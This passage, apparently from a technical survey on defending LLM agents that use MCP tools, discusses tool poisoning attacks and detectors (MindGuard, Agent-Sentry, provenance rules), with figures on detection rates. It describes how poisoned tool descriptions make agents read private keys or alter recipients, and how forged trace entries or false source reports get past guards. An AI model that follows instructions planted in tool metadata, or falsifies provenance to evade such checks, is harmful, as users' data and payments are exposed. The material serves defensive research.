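A guard can therefore accept untrusted hints that make it more cautious and ignore those that make it less cautious. For a client that strictly follows MCP's defaults, this is the same as ignoring all untrusted annotations, since the client already treats an unannotated tool as destructive and open-world. The hints matter more to a client that relaxes the defaults. For example, a client might let weather tools run without confirmation but ask the user if one is annotated as making changes.

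Other signals, such as a tool's name, can expose some false hints. If a tool named `delete_file` is marked read-only, the guard should apply the stricter class. Agreement between the name and the hint is much weaker evidence, because the same author wrote both. If every malicious tool is marked read-only, and so are half of the honest ones, the marking doubles the odds that a tool is malicious.

Honest authors can also supply poor metadata. In the July 2026 census of 98,291 tools, servers that used annotations tended to repeat the same ones across their tools. On the median server, the most common combination of hints covered 79.4% of the tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* concludes that the presence of a field is weak evidence that anyone chose its value. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so the census can't show how many of the hints were true.

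Descriptions can be wrong too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers disclose any side functions, changes to data and outside data flows, and claim only what the code does. It also recommends that clients vet tools before showing them to an agent, for example by checking the description for consistency, and isolate those whose behaviour is uncertain. Comparing a description with the code requires access to the code, which a client's operator may not have for a remote server.

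### Descriptions that mislead the agent

A false description can also influence calls to other tools. The harness puts the description of every available tool into the model's context, usually before the agent acts. In a tool poisoning attack, a malicious server includes an instruction to the agent in one of its tool descriptions. The agent may then misuse a legitimate tool, even if the poisoned tool never runs.

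*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms of this attack. In one, the agent makes a call unrelated to the request, such as reading a private key when the user asked for a new folder. In the other, the agent chooses the right tool but changes an argument, such as the recipient of an email. In both cases, the tool that runs is legitimate and its metadata may be entirely true, so a guard that checks only that tool's identity and annotations finds nothing wrong.

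A poisoned tool description can also produce false provenance. CaMeL, which plans the flow of data before the agent reads anything else, can enforce a policy that email recipients must come from the user. But its planning model reads the tool descriptions along with the user's request. If the planner copies an attacker's address from a description into the plan, CaMeL records the address as coming from the user, and the policy allows the email.

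MindGuard tries to find out which text influenced the call. When a language model writes a token, it gives a numerical weight, called attention, to each earlier token in its context. MindGuard uses these weights in four steps:

1. It divides the context into the user's request, the description of each tool and the results of earlier calls. It also separates the choice of tool from the argument values, because copying an argument produces much stronger attention than choosing a tool.
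2. It combines the attention from the model's layers, giving the middle layers more weight, and removes tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.
3. It measures the influence of each part of the context by adding up the squares of its attention weights. Squaring stops thousands of tiny weights from adding up to a large total.
4. It compares the influence of each tool that the agent didn't call with the influence of the sources that ought to matter.

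The comparison in the last step is a ratio:

$$\alpha = \frac{w_{\text{other}}}{w_{\text{user}} + w_{\text{called}}}$$

Here $w_{\text{other}}$ is the influence of an uncalled tool's description, $w_{\text{user}}$ that of the user's request, and $w_{\text{called}}$ that of the called tool's description. MindGuard flags the call if $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold and identifies the uncalled tool as the source. For instance, $\alpha$ is 1.0 with influences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and about 0.06 in an ordinary call with influences of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4.

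Wang and colleagues tested this on five small open models, running two of them both with and without written reasoning. They used two kinds of benign call: harder ones, where a poisoned description was present but the agent had ignored it, and easier ones, where every description was clean. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, based on 68 poisoned calls, 744 harder benign calls and 479 easier ones.

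| Threshold | Poisoned calls flagged | Benign calls flagged, poisoned description present | Benign calls flagged, clean descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

At the highest threshold, the likelihood ratio is about 100 even against the harder benign calls. This is a strong result, but it comes from only 68 attacks on one model. Across all seven configurations, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.908 to 0.991 with the harder benign calls and from 0.971 to 0.999 with the easier ones. When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the right tool in 95.5% to 100% of cases. The analysis took less than a second and needed no further model calls.

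The main practical limit of MindGuard is that it needs the model's attention weights. Companies that run their own models and providers of closed models can get these weights, but an operator who uses a model through an ordinary web service usually can't. That operator would have to rely on the provider to run the check.

Attention to a description also doesn't prove that the description caused the agent's decision. An attacker might write a description that changes the decision while attracting little attention. Wang and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because a description has to have considerable influence on the model's processing to change its decision. They point out that MindGuard caught some subtle attacks in the benchmark, but acknowledge that their argument is not a proof.

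MindGuard's ratio doesn't cover calls to the poisoned tool itself. Suppose an outside courier writes in its tool's description that the tool needs the whole conversation to track a parcel. Because the description belongs to the called tool, its influence goes into the denominator and makes the call look more normal. The schema would also make a long argument seem acceptable. Wang and colleagues leave such calls to ordinary permission checks. A guard could stop this one by using facts that the courier didn't write, such as the company's confidentiality label on the system prompt and its record that the courier is an outside party.

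### Sources reported by the agent

Agent-Sentry, the guard that Sequeira and colleagues built, relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. Its software adds instructions to the agent's system prompt and fields to each tool's schema. The agent names the source of each value in these fields and states whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes the fields before the tool runs.

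These reports are weak evidence because they come from the same model that an attacker may have hijacked. A planted instruction could tell the agent to name the user as the source of an account number, and a confused agent might do this by itself. Agent-Sentry therefore checks the reports in several ways:

- If the agent claims to have copied a value from a trusted source, the guard searches that source for the value.
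- The guard also searches earlier untrusted results for the value, whatever source the agent named.
- If the agent names a source that doesn't exist in the trace, the guard treats the source as unknown.
- If the call reaches the language-model judge, the judge's instructions tell it to inspect untrusted results that the agent read but didn't name.

If the agent reports that an attacker's account number came from the user, a search of the user's message won't find the number, and a second search will find it in an email. The guard can then disregard the agent's report.

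Exact searches work well for account numbers and addresses, but they can miss a value that the agent has rewritten or summarized. A match also shows only that a value appeared in a source, not that the agent took it from there. If the user's message and a planted instruction both contain a colleague's address, the search can't show which one led the agent to write to her.

Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the checks reduce their dependence on the agent's reports but don't remove it. They tested three injection styles, which varied the wording of the attack but did not target the provenance reports. They suggest training the agent on clear examples of provenance or using a separate model to track sources.

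The harness can sometimes record where an argument came from. For example, when FIDES passes a hidden result to a tool as a variable, the harness has a record of which result supplied the argument. This works well when the agent passes on a whole value, but is less precise when a model combines several sources into new text.

### False records in the trace

The replay study's payee rule looks for known payees in the trace, so it doesn't depend on the agent's reports. But outsiders write some of the text in the trace, and the rule recognizes a sender or recipient field by its format, which anyone can imitate.

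Kekatos and colleagues tested this weakness on successful attacks that their payee and recipient rules had flagged. They added one line to the record of each run, listing the attacker's account or address as a directory entry would, and reapplied the rules. They also tested a stricter rule that accepts a value only if it came from a lookup the agent had issued.

| | Banking | Workspace |
|---|---|---|
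| Flagged attacks tested | 403 | 203 |
| Verdicts reversed under the original rule | 379 (94.0%) | 201 (99.0%) |
| Verdicts reversed under the stricter rule | 0 | 0 |
| Successful attacks flagged without a false entry, either rule | 70.0% | 39.2% |
| Benign runs flagged, either rule | 24.0% | 10.9% |

The false entry changed only the guard's verdict, so a more capable agent would not have prevented the reversal. Mentioning the account in ordinary prose had no effect because the rule does not use free text.

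If attackers added such an entry to every banking run, the original rule would flag only 24 of 576 successful attacks (4.2%) but still flag 24.0% of benign runs. Its likelihood ratio would fall from 2.92 to 0.17, so a flag would be evidence that a run was benign.

#### Binding a result to its lookup

Accepting payees only from tool results, and not from other messages, isn't enough to fix this, because the planted entry can itself take the form of a tool result. The workspace rule already had this restriction, and the false entries still reversed 99% of its verdicts.

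The stricter rule also requires the result to answer a call:

$$\mathit{known}(p) \leftrightarrow \bullet\,(\mathit{lookup}(t) \land \bigcirc\, \mathit{result}(t, p))$$

The symbol $\bullet$ means "at the previous step" and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step". A payee $p$ therefore becomes known when the result of a lookup $t$ contains $p$ and comes directly after $t$. For example, if the agent asks for past transactions and the bank returns a supplier's account number, the supplier becomes known. A fake transaction list doesn't make any payee known if the agent hadn't asked for past transactions.

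The harness can apply this rule reliably because it runs the lookups itself. It doesn't have to depend on the format of a piece of text or on the agent's account of where a value came from.

The stricter rule flagged the same number of attacks and benign runs as the original when there were no false entries. But few benign runs could have produced extra false alarms, because the stricter rule can add a flag only where the original rule had accepted a payee or recipient that a simple action-class rule would have flagged. Only five benign runs in banking and two in the workspace met that condition. A tool that delivers results late or in several parts might cause false alarms that didn't occur in these runs.

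#### Attackers the rule does not stop

Kekatos and colleagues name two kinds of attacker that the rule doesn't cover. One can forge a matching lookup, so that the false result appears to answer a real call. The other controls the tool that the agent queries, so a genuine lookup returns a false answer.

Operators also need to decide which tools count as lookups. The false entries in the test didn't correspond to any tool call, but many prompt injections arrive inside the result of a genuine call, such as an email returned by `read_inbox`. If reading the inbox counted as a lookup, a directory-like line in an email could still make the guard treat an attacker's account as known. The guard should accept payees from the bank's transaction records, not from the mailbox. Even a genuine record doesn't prove that someone is trustworthy. For example, the workspace rule counts anyone who has written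 to the user as a contact, which may include an attacker.

The paper proposes three further conditions. A trusted contact must have been known before the session began, an approval must cover the exact payee and amount, and the user must explicitly confirm any new payee. The first would stop an attacker from becoming a contact during the same session, and the last would give the user a chance to notice an unfamiliar account. None of the three has been tested, because the benchmarks don't record the fields these conditions need.

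#### Why the test needs an adversary

No attacker in the original AgentDojo recordings tried to imitate a directory entry. The attackers' account numbers appeared in free text, which both rules ignore, and the legitimate payees appeared in the results of real lookups, which both rules accept. The two rules therefore had the same detection and false-positive rates, and the test with missing fields showed no benefit from requiring a trusted source.

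The attackers in those recordings also weren't trying to get past a provenance rule, so they had no reason to imitate an entry. An attacker who knows about the guard would have a reason to. To compare the two rules, an operator has to plant false records in the test runs. More runs without them would make the error rates more precise but wouldn't show which rule an attacker could defeat.
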